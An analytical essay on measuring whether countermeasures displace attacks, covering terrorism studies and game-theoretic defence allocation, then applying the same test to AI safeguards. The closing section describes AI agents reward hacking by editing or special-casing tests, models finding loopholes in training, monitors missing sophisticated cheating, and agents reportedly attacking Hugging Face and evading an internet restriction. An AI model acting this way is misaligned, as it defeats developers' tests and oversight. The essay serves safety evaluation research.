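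Hepworth (2014), in *Terrorist retaliation*, compared attacks by al-Qaeda and related groups before and after the killings of four leaders, including Osama bin Laden, and found no sign of backlash. The frequency, types and targets of attacks did not change significantly. But Hepworth tracked attacks for only two months after each killing, and a complicated attack may take longer than that to prepare.

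Selection and war together could plausibly explain most of the rise in the fatal share. Backlash remains possible, but showing it would require evidence that the number of fatal attacks on Americans rose outside war zones, which a higher fatal share doesn't establish.

### Adding the cost of the measure

A countermeasure also does harm through what it costs. If *c* is the cost for each targeted attack prevented, and the weights are in money, the measure is worthwhile only if

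w(prevented attack) > s × w(added attack) + c

Landes's lowest estimate of *c*, the cost of airport screening per hijacking deterred, was $3.24 million. With a substitution rate of 1.09, screening would be worth its cost only if a hijacking did 9 per cent more damage than the attack that replaced it, plus at least $3.24 million. Passengers' time should be added if the estimate of *c* leaves it out.

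Broad programmes are harder to justify in this way. Lum and colleagues report that US homeland security spending outside the defence budget rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. If a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, the additional $23 billion would have to prevent 2,300 deaths a year, or equivalent harm, to be worthwhile. International terrorism killed 3,295 people worldwide in 2001, most of them on 11 September, and 725 in 2002. The spending might still be worthwhile if it prevents another attack on the scale of 11 September every year or two, but the absence of such attacks doesn't show that the spending prevented them. Some of the money also pays for things that have other benefits, such as emergency medical care.

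### When to call the result undecided

If deaths, injuries and days in captivity all fall, harm from attacks has fallen whatever weight each is given. If some rise and others fall, the analyst should recalculate the total change in harm with the lowest and highest weights that a reasonable person might choose, and with both ends of the confidence intervals for the changes in attacks. If harm rises in some of these calculations and falls in others, the result is undecided.

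The pooled airport figures fail this test because the result depends on how hijackings are weighted against other events. In the invented case, a hijacking does half as much damage as another event if only deaths count, which gives a significant rise in harm, and four times as much if only captivity counts, which gives a significant fall. The case that screening reduced harm has to rest on other evidence, chiefly that most hijackers were not terrorists and that a hijacking can end in catastrophe. For attacks on Americans abroad since 2001, the uncertainty is in the counts, since it isn't clear whether fatal attacks rose or fell over the whole period.

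Counting deaths directly avoids having to weight attacks by an average death toll, but a few large attacks can dominate the total. Deaths from international terrorism fell by 78 per cent between 2001 and 2002, mainly because no attack in 2002 was on the scale of 11 September. The average number of deaths per attack also changes for reasons unrelated to any one countermeasure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Terrorism Trends*, attacks worldwide killed about three people on average in 2015 and fewer than two by 2021. Applying the 2015 average to attacks in 2021 would overstate deaths by at least half.

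As with the embassy results, an inconclusive result isn't evidence that the measure had no effect. The evaluator should publish the change in each kind of attack and the break-even ratio along with the conclusion, so that readers who weigh captivity differently can redo the calculation.

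## Choosing what to protect when attackers respond

A government can also use harm weights before it spends anything, to identify the attacks it has most reason to fear. But it can't simply protect the targets where an attack would do the most damage, because attackers may see the new defences and strike elsewhere. Economists and political scientists have studied the choice of what to protect using game theory, the study of decisions that depend on how an opponent will respond.

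*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) and *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) use similar models. The government divides its money among several sites, and the attackers look at the defences and then pick a site. If they want to do as much damage as possible, they strike the site with the highest expected loss, which is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. The government should therefore spend on that site until another site's expected loss is just as high, and then spend on both.

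### Three sites

Suppose a successful attack would cost 100 at a stadium, 60 at a railway station and 30 at a courthouse. An attack on an unprotected site always succeeds, and each unit of spending on a site cuts the chance of success there by one percentage point. The expected losses are then:

| Spending | Stadium | Station | Courthouse | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
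| 40 on the stadium | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 80 on the stadium | 20 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 55 on the stadium, 25 on the station | 45 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 70 on the stadium, 50 on the station | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Spending the first 40 units on the stadium reduces the worst loss from 100 to 60. Spending another 40 there would not reduce it further, because the attackers would go to the station instead. If the government spends 55 of the 80 units on the stadium and 25 on the station, the worst loss falls to 45. The courthouse should get no money until the government has 120 units to spend, because the attackers have a better target until then.

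The answer would be different for a danger that doesn't respond to defences, such as fire. If a fire were equally likely at each site and protection worked the same way, spending all 80 units on the stadium would give an average loss of 36.7, compared with 40 for the split. A government that plans for terrorism as it plans for fires will therefore spend too much on protecting its most valuable site.

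### When attackers value the sites differently

Attackers may not rank targets by how much an attack would harm the victims. Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2005) gives the example of landmarks that people in the Middle East would recognise, which may attract al-Qaeda more than the likely deaths and economic damage would suggest. In the model Bier built with her co-authors, the attackers know how much they value each target, but the government has only a rough idea.

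A site can therefore be too secure. Suppose the attackers have a grudge against the courthouse and value a successful attack there at 100, compared with 60 at the stadium and 40 at the station. The losses to the public are still 30 at the courthouse, 100 at the stadium and 60 at the station. If the government spends 30 on the courthouse, an attack there is worth 70 to the attackers, so they still choose it, and the expected loss is 21. If it spends 50, an attack there is worth only 50, so they switch to the stadium and the expected loss rises to 100. The extra 20 units of protection would leave the government worse off even if they were free.

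It could fix this by also spending 20 on the stadium. An attack there would then be worth 48 to the attackers, so they would stay with the courthouse, and the expected loss would fall to 15.

A government that is unsure what attackers want should be more careful about strengthening a minor target. For example, the attackers might be equally likely to value the courthouse at 80 or 120. If the government spends 20 on protecting the courthouse, they attack it in either case, and the loss is 24. If it spends 40, they attack the stadium instead half the time, and the average loss rises to 59.

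Bier suggests that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defence is working. This is true in the model, but people who work in a courthouse would probably not accept it as a reason to have fewer guards. Relying on it would also be risky, because the calculation depends on knowing fairly well what the attackers want.

### Measures that protect every site

In one setting Powell analyses, the government can also spend on border defence, intelligence or operations against the group, which protect all the sites if they succeed. Suppose better intelligence cuts an attack's chance of success by 20 per cent at every site. If the government has already spent 40 units on the stadium, the worst loss falls from 60 to 48. To reach 48 with site defences alone, it would have to spend 52 units on the stadium and 20 on the station, a total of 72. That is 32 more than it has already spent, so the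 intelligence is worth buying if it costs less than 32 units.

That figure depends on how much the government has already spent:

| Already spent on sites | Worst loss | With better intelligence | Extra site spending for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 48 | 32 |
| 80 | 45 | 36 | 24 |
| 120 | 30 | 24 | 36 |

Reducing the worst loss through site defences takes more resources when several sites are equally attractive, because the government has to improve defences at all of them. When the stadium alone is the most attractive site, one unit reduces the worst loss by one point. Once the station is equally attractive, the same reduction takes about 2.7 units, and once the courthouse is too, it takes 6.

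With 1,000 stadiums, it would take 1,000 units. Bier concludes that trying to protect many similar targets is hopeless, and that a government should either concentrate on a few attractive ones or make attacks more costly to carry out.

A measure that cuts the chance of success equally at every site gives attackers no reason to switch sites. Neither does a cut in the group's budget, as long as it affects every attack equally.

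Attackers may also decide that no target is worth attacking. Bier represents this with an opportunity cost, which includes any aid or goodwill the attackers would lose by attacking and the retaliation they expect. If the attackers gain exactly what the public loses and will attack only for an expected gain above 50, about 67 units of site defence are enough to deter them. If the government can raise that threshold to 60, it needs only 40 units.

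Raising the attackers' opportunity cost can increase or reduce the amount worth spending on sites. When that cost is 10, deterrence would take 240 units of spending, which may be more than it is worth. At 50, deterrence becomes affordable, and above 100 the sites need no protection. Bier points out that this is why countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

The weak point in the case for general measures is the invented figure of 20 per cent. An airport can test its detectors by sending someone through with a dummy gun, but it's much harder to estimate how many attacks an extra hundred intelligence analysts would stop. A general measure can also miss some attackers altogether, as border controls miss those who already live in the country.

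### Why governments may prefer defences that voters can see

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, distinguishes measures against a specific tactic, such as airport metal detectors, from general measures, such as intelligence work. Voters can observe the tactic-specific measures but not the general ones. In his model, as *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* explains, the government can gain by diverting some of the counter-terrorism budget to other uses. Voters respond by re-electing governments that provide visible protection, so governments overspend on it.

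The three sites show why voters might reasonably do this. Suppose the government has 60 units and better intelligence costs 20:

| What the government does | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Spends 40 on the stadium and 20 on intelligence | 48 |
| Spends all 60 on the stadium and the station | 52.5 |
| Spends 40 on the stadium and diverts the other 20 | 60 |

Voters would prefer the government to buy the intelligence, but they can't tell that apart from diverting the money, because they see only 40 units of protection at the stadium either way. If they insist on seeing all 60 units, the worst loss is 52.5, which is higher than 48 but lower than 60. Even a government that wanted to spend the money well would then have to buy the less effective defences to be re-elected.

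An independent body that could check secret spending might therefore improve security more than additional barriers would. The model implies this, but no one has tested it, and the model leaves out some benefits of visible defences, such as making passengers less afraid.

Politics can also direct money to the wrong places. Bier reports that Congress guaranteed each American state 0.75 per cent of federal grants for terrorism preparedness, so the fifty states shared 37.5 per cent of the money regardless of risk. Another programme was supposed to help the cities at greatest risk, but its list grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural county in Washington state complained that the county was getting equipment that it wouldn't use and that Seattle needed.

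This problem differs from the one in Bueno de Mesquita's model because here everyone can see that the spending is badly distributed, but a congressman from a state at low risk of attack has no reason to turn the money down.

### When one defender's safety is another's risk

The discussion so far has assumed that a single government chooses all the defences. When each site has its own owner, the owners tend to spend too much in total. Bier and colleagues found that defenders do better when one authority allocates the money.

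Suppose two owners would each lose 100 in a successful attack on their building, and each has spent 30 on security, measured in the same units. The attackers choose between the buildings at random, so each owner expects to lose 35. If one owner spends another unit, the attackers choose the neighbour's building. The first owner's expected loss falls from 35 to zero, while the neighbour's doubles to 70. The neighbour then spends another unit, and the attackers again choose at random. Together the owners have paid 2 to reduce their total expected loss by 1, and each still has a reason to spend more.

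Real attackers would probably not notice a difference of one percentage point, so the race would be slower than this. But defenders have this incentive whenever they care mostly about their own losses. According to Bier, the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express when it made the mail more secure. She suggests that insurers could help, because a company that insures both buildings has no interest in moving an attack from one to the other.

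Some kinds of security have the opposite effect. A company that keeps viruses off its computers is less likely to infect others. Each company therefore has an incentive to rely on the others' security, and they all spend too little on their own.

Countries have an incentive to rely too much on defences that deflect attacks to their neighbours and too little on offensive measures that protect several countries. Suppose a border wall costs 10, saves the country that builds it 20 and causes its neighbours 18 in losses from extra attacks. The country gains 10, but the world as a whole loses 8. Now suppose a campaign against a terrorist group costs 30 and saves each of three countries 20. The total gain would be 30, but no country would pay for the campaign alone. Gaibulloev and Sandler argue that governments do make both mistakes, especially when the same group threatens several countries.

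Gutfraind (2010), in *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups*, tried to estimate which countries would bear the cost. In his model, a terrorist cell can attack at home, attack abroad or give up. Each possible attack is a path through a network, and its net cost to the cell is

barriers to travel + risk of interception − value of the target

He estimated travel barriers from migration between countries, the risk of interception from public spending on law and order, and the value of a target from the country's GDP. The chance that a cell chooses a path is proportional to e^(−0.1 × net cost), so cells usually take the path with the lowest net cost but sometimes choose another.

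On Gutfraind's scale, the United States is worth 54 to attackers, Japan 24.1, Germany 9.5, the United Kingdom 7.8 and France 6.8. In a simplified version of the model with only these five countries and equal travel barriers, the United States attracts 92 per cent of plots and Japan 5 per cent. If the United States becomes inaccessible, each of the other four receives about 13 times as many plots as before, and Japan's share rises to 63 per cent. In the full model too, the risk to every other country rises, and Japan has the largest absolute increase. Gutfraind suggests that this conflict of interest may partly explain why countries find it hard to share intelligence.

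However, he assumes in his main calculations that cells never give up. Every plot that can't reach the United States must then go somewhere else, which fixes the substitution rate at 1. In the five-country version, if giving up is worth 30 on the same scale, closing the United States causes many cells to abandon their plots, and the substitution rate falls to about 0.45.

In a separate analysis of deterrence, Gutfraind found that attacks decline only when giving up is worth about 35 or more to cells. That calculation assumes they can still attack the United States. If they lost that target, their best one, a lower value would be enough to make them stop.

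GDP is also a crude measure of what terrorists want. The model predicts that the United States will attract nearly all transnational plots, but France, the United Kingdom and other countries suffered many of the Islamist attacks recorded between 1990 and 2008. Gutfraind attributes this partly to groups with a grievance against one country. Such groups would not attack Japan instead if their target became harder to reach. The model shows how one country's defences can endanger others, but the studies of actual attacks after 2001 are a better guide to how often this happens.

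### What the models leave out

**Attackers with fixed aims.** Some attackers will strike the same target however well the government protects it. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) allows for this by treating attackers as only partly strategic. If the attackers in the three-site example will always attack the stadium, the government should spend all 80 units there, which reduces the loss to 20.

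A defender that isn't sure whether attackers will switch targets can compare the two plans. Splitting the spending between the stadium and the station gives a loss of 45 in either case. Spending everything on the stadium gives a loss of 20 if the attackers are fixed on it and 60 if they aren't, so it is better on average only if the chance that they are fixed is above 37.5 per cent. Evidence of little substitution after earlier programmes is therefore a reason to concentrate spending on the most attractive target, provided the same kind of attacker is still the main threat.

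Strong defences can also attract attackers, as the research on aviation security suggested. Bier adds the example of hackers who enjoy breaking into well-protected systems.

**Hidden defences.** In these models it is usually better to make defences public, because attackers who can see that the most valuable sites are strong may choose something less harmful. Secrecy wouldn't improve on the split of 55 and 25, since the expected loss is the same at both sites. But secrecy can help when a defence can't be split. Suppose one air marshal could stop any hijacking on his flight, and two flights each have a possible loss of 100. If the attackers know which flight he is on, they attack the other and the loss is 100, but if he chooses at random and keeps it secret, the expected loss is 50.

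Publicity can also reveal a weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a government that knows which of its sites are weak, but attackers don't. Spending heavily on a weak site strengthens it but may also reveal that it was weak, so the government can do better by leaving its spending unchanged.

In *Choosing what to protect*, Hausken points out that Bier and her colleagues don't model how much effort attackers put in. If attackers respond to a stronger wall by building a bigger bomb, a unit of protection achieves less than it appears to.

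Offensive measures protect every site only if they don't create more attackers. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* describes a two-period model by Jacobson and Kaplan in which strikes on a group reduce attacks at first but help it recruit for later ones. A government that looks ahead may therefore accept more attacks now to have fewer later. In a model by Rosendorff and Sandler, an aggressive campaign meant to prevent spectacular attacks can encourage them.

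According to a WashU news article on Bueno de Mesquita's research, extremists may deliberately provoke harsh measures against a whole population because these can turn people against the government. Intelligence work that targets a few suspects carries less of this risk than mass arrests, although both are general measures.

In the three-site example, raids that cut the chance of success by 20 per cent reduce the expected loss from each attack from 60 to 48. If the raids also bring in enough recruits to increase the number of attacks by 25 per cent, the total expected loss returns to its original level, and any larger increase makes the raids harmful.

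## Applying the same test to safeguards on AI systems

AI developers have much the same problem as the governments that tried to stop hijackings. An AI agent, meaning a model that can act through software tools, may be able to do damage in several ways, and a safeguard often blocks only one. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might edit the tests instead. If the developer locks the test files, the agent may repair the program, give up, or write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Researchers call both ways of gaming the tests reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the designers wanted.

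Locking the files would end test editing, but the company can't tell whether it has reduced cheating until it counts the other methods too.

### What can switch

In AI, three different things can switch, and each leaves its traces in a different place:

| What switches | How it happens | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A system working on a task | One approach fails and the system tries another | Other harmful actions in the same run |
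| A training process | Training reinforces whatever still earns a high score | The trained model's behaviour, perhaps much later in training |
| A person | One model refuses a request and the user tries a different model | Misuse of other models, often where nobody can observe it |

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If developers stop one exploit from earning a high score, training can still reinforce another, even though the training process doesn't choose anything.

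*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed, and developers have to change what they reward. In the second, the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing rule, which developers have to fix. A developer who patches the environment when the score is at fault closes one route but still rewards the system for finding another.

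### What carries over from terrorist groups

An AI agent has limited steps and computing power for each task, so the budget model applies to it reasonably well. Making one route harder uses up steps or makes other routes relatively more attractive. Routes can also share inputs. If two kinds of damage both require the same password or internet access, withdrawing that input makes both harder, much as cutting a terrorist group's funds reduces every kind of attack.

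An AI system doesn't fear prison or death, and it loses little when an attempt fails. A terrorist group that loses a team has to recruit and train another, while a developer or user can start a thousand copies of a model in minutes. The invented group that could only hijack needed a year to learn kidnapping, but an agent may try ten approaches in an hour. I therefore expect AI systems to switch methods faster than terrorists do, if they are capable of another route.

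Other differences favour the defender. A developer can withdraw an agent's access, stop every copy running on its own computers, and retrain the model. It can also keep a full record of what the agent did, which no government has for a terrorist cell. Most of these advantages disappear once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can then run a private copy.

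### Running the same task with the route open and closed

A developer can run an AI system on the same task many times with a route open and many times with it closed, keeping everything else the same. Researchers can't do this for the metal detectors introduced in 1973, and their effect is hard to isolate because a hijacking agreement with Cuba came into force around the same time.

Suppose the developer does 1,000 runs each way. With route A open, the system does damage by route A in 80 runs and by route B in 20. With A closed, it uses B in 50:

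| | Route A | Route B | Harmful runs | Total harm if B is three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A open | 80 | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| A closed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

The substitution rate is 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375. The number of harmful runs halves, but total harm rises from 140 to 150. Closing A reduces harm only if B is less than about 2.7 times as harmful as A (80 ÷ 30).

A thousand runs are enough to establish that harmful runs became rarer, but not that total harm rose. If the runs are independent, the difference of 10 in total harm has a standard error of about 26. It would take about 26,000 runs in each condition for the same difference per run to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, and about twice as many to detect it four times in five. That many runs may be feasible for a short software task. Researchers comparing fortified and unfortified embassies cannot enlarge their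 sample in this way, because they cannot create more embassies or more years.

Repeating one task thousands of times gives a precise answer about that task only, so the developer should use many different tasks and run each one with the route open and with it closed. Each run also has to continue after the system fails at the closed route, because otherwise the test can't show whether the system switches to another route.

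The developer should count attempts as well as successes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a blocked action doesn't mean the system is well behaved, and that researchers rarely measure attempts. The FAA's hijacking records had the same gap because they left out people whom guards arrested at the gate. If the system still attempts route A in 80 of 1,000 runs after the developer closes it, the safeguard is working but the tendency is unchanged, and the damage could return if someone reopened the route by mistake.

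*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, recommends that reports on reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Few of the studies below fully follow the last recommendation, because most report how often a system cheats in total, or which exploit comes first, without reporting how the use of each exploit changes.

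### Switching within a task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the closest published test of how an agent behaves with a route open and with it closed. The researchers altered the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by cheating, so its pass rate directly measures how often it cheats. The models tested date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the comparisons between safeguards matter more than the rates.

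On the harder set, which uses real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on about 50 per cent. More than 79 per cent of the Claude models' cheating consisted of editing the tests, but GPT-5 also used three subtler methods, each in more than 14 per cent of its successful cheats. One was writing code that gives special answers to the test cases.

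These proportions allow a rough prediction of how much cheating would remain if the models never switched methods. Making the tests read-only would cut Opus 4.1's cheating from 50 per cent of tasks to at most about 10. GPT-5's would fall no lower than 23 per cent, because at least 42 per cent of its cheating didn't involve editing the tests. Any cheating above these levels would be substitution. Zhong and colleagues report that read-only tests worked particularly well against models such as Opus 4.1, but didn't eliminate the other methods. This fits the criminologists' view that attackers differ in which alternatives they know, although the original mix of methods could also fully explain the difference between models.

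Safeguards that didn't depend on the method of cheating had larger effects:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests from the agent | Fell to near zero | The agent solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Tell the agent to stop and report flawed tests (simpler tasks) | GPT-5: 92% → 1%; OpenAI's o3: over 85% → 33% | A similar change mattered much less on the harder tasks |
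| Let the agent hand an impossible task to a person | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12% | Much less effect on Opus 4.1 |

The option to hand over a task greatly reduced cheating by two of the models. It resembles policies that make nonviolent action easier for a political movement. It probably works because it gives an agent a permitted way to finish, whereas locking the tests leaves the agent with a task it still can't complete without cheating.

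Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on the harder tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. It also raised honest performance from 80 to 83 per cent, so limiting attempts to curb cheating would also lower honest performance.

### Switching during training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict which loophole a model will learn next when a developer closes one before training. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a second model to judge its answers. Judge models sometimes accept worthless answers, including a single bracket or the words "Thought process:".

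They predicted that the first exploit to take hold would be the one with the highest "exposure", which is the number of rewarded responses it can expect in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses using the exploit × chance that the judge accepts it

To make exploitation likely enough to study, Lyu and colleagues first trained the model on examples of 14 exploits in varying amounts. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with one exploit blocked by a rule. Their forecasts, recorded before training, named the first exploit to take hold in three of the four.

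A developer who stops checking too soon after blocking one exploit can miss the one that replaces it. Suppose exploit X makes up 3 per cent of the 256 responses in each step and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, so its exposure is about 4.6 rewarded responses per step. Exploit Y makes up 1 per cent and the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, so its exposure is about 2.3. If an exploit takes hold after about 500 rewarded responses, X takes hold near step 109. If X is blocked, Y takes hold near step 217. A developer who stopped checking at step 150 would conclude that the block had worked. The real process is faster, because each reward makes the exploit more common, but the order would be the same.

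A block can also stop exploitation for the length of a training run. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, so blocking X might be enough if every other exploit had a lower exposure. But a longer run could give a rarer exploit time to take hold. The model was also small, and the researchers had planted the exploits and saw no exploitation without planting.

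Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied much longer runs of patching. They built 72 simulated rule systems, some based on real regulations with their later amendments removed, and rewarded a model for good outcomes under the rules. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a written patch, and any later strategy that violated it earned nothing. In five of the systems, they continued patching for 100 rounds. New loopholes kept accumulating to the end, although the highest scores came early in most of these systems.

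The falling scores suggest that the later loopholes were poorer substitutes, at least for the model, but these loopholes may not have done less damage, since the score measures what the model gained. The experiment was also designed to encourage switching, as it gave no reward for old exploits and extra reward for beating the previous best score. It therefore shows that these rule systems had many loopholes, but not how quickly ordinary training would find them. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of many patches to their wording, which ruled out the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact.

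Harsher penalties in the scoring did little more. Multiplying them by 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes that regulators had historically closed. A loophole complies with the rules by definition, so a heavier penalty for breaking them may never apply to it.

Developers can also look for the next route before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an AI agent that searched the training tasks for exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen during training. They closed these and reran the agent, repeating this until it found no successful exploit in any task. This is better than waiting for each exploit to appear, because training never rewards the ones the agent finds. It can't rule out exploits the agent missed, and a model that improves during training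 may become better at finding them than the agent was.

### Misbehaviours that rise and fall together

Some kinds of misbehaviour may be complements, although the studies so far treat exploits as substitutes. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned reward hacking in training also began to misbehave in other ways. If one learned tendency causes several kinds of damage, preventing one kind could reduce the others, and the substitution rate would then be negative.

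*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides weaker evidence that training on reward hacking leads to broader misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and compared it with a version that had not seen them. Both scored 0 per cent on the researchers' main measure of broader misbehaviour. The reward-hacking version did show more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona", which they regard as a possible early warning. The spread of misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the model, the training and the measure.

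If misbehaviours do spread together, closing a loophole before training can prevent the model from learning a tendency to misbehave, while closing it afterwards only blocks one way of acting on that tendency. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some support for acting early. It removed examples of cheating from the data used in an early stage of training, and reward hacking then stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed.

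Without this filter, applying a fixed penalty whenever the researchers detected cheating also allowed the model's real performance to recover. In the simulated regulations, by contrast, heavier penalties had little effect, probably because they covered only behaviour the regulations already described, whereas the *Countdown-Code* penalty applied to the cheating itself.

A safeguard could also reduce one failure and worsen another without anyone noticing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and reward hacking. Their main experiments targeted one failure at a time. They checked that general ability had not fallen, but acknowledge that a different failure could have emerged without affecting the score.

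Two further experiments therefore scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. All ten improved in 116 of 340 trained versions of the smaller model and 141 of 227 of the larger. Help with harmful requests got worse most often, in 135 versions of the smaller model and 51 of the larger. Few of these changes were distinguishable from sampling noise. A check for significant worsening in any of the ten behaviours rejected only two versions of the smaller model and none of the larger.

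Many versions became safer partly by refusing harmless requests. These refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected versions of the smaller model and were a factor in 84 of the 90 for the larger. An evaluator who counted only harmful behaviour would have chosen a version of the smaller model that refused too much, because its safety score was more than twice that of the best version that passed.

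Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when developers train against a single test. One method closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2 per cent of the gap and widened it by 12 per cent, respectively. The other forms of attack hardly became more effective, but this does not show that the substitution rate would be near zero. The tests presented each form in fixed amounts, whereas a real attacker could switch from a form that no longer works to another that works about as well as before.

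### People who change models

A developer can refuse a dangerous request or ban the user, but the user may go to another company or download an open-weight model, one whose weights are published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

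Price would not discourage the switch. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The main obstacle is that the alternatives are less capable, but this gap is temporary.

Suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model and one in five succeeds, causing 20 incidents. The developer blocks them all, 60 move to an open-weight model, and one in ten of those succeeds, so incidents fall to 6. Seven months later, open-weight models are as good as the closed one was, and the same 60 people cause 12 incidents. The block has still prevented some damage, and it has given defenders time to repair the weaknesses these people would exploit. AISI also describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a period in which to prepare.

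The gap may be wider for the most advanced skills. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements it saw in closed models in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later evaluated Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattack tasks but was well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping. These results can't be converted into a gap in months because the institutes used a different test.

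Comparing attempts at a task with a route open and with it closed can't show how many people switch to another route. That requires records of real misuse, and nobody can monitor a model that someone runs on a private computer. A developer that counts misuse only on its own service will see misuse fall there after adding a safeguard, but will miss any rise elsewhere.

### Whether the next route is always there

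One view is that closing routes one at a time is futile because a capable system will find another. The simulated regulations and Xiaomi's search for exploits both support this view, as do two incidents at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access.

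These incidents show that agents can find routes their developers have left open. They are not enough to calculate a substitution rate, because there is no count of similar runs in which nothing happened and no comparison with runs in which the route was closed. Even the number of events is unclear, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents joined the July attack, which could count as one event or as 700.

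The opposing view is that general safeguards, and combinations of safeguards, reduce total misbehaviour even though each one has gaps. Hidden tests and filtered training data both brought cheating close to zero, and neither depended on guessing the next exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise argues that developers should change the reward, the training and the evaluation together instead of patching one behaviour at a time. OpenAI's response to the September incident was also general. The company said it would pause most training and tool use for its most capable models, though a government has no equivalent way to pause a terrorist group.

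The two views differ mainly on whether safeguards fail on the same runs. Suppose 100 runs would do damage, a restriction stops 80 of them, and a monitor catches 60 per cent of the rest. Eight get through. But the runs that get past the restriction may be the most sophisticated, and the monitor may catch only 20 per cent of those, in which case 16 get through. Zhong and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect this, since AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the harder ones. The combination still stops most of the damage in both cases, but a developer who assumed a 60 per cent catch rate in the second case would expect 8 failures when there were 16.

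Developers can measure substitution directly by running the same tasks with each safeguard alone and then with both. They should repeat the tests for each new model, because a route that was too difficult for one model may be easy for its successor.
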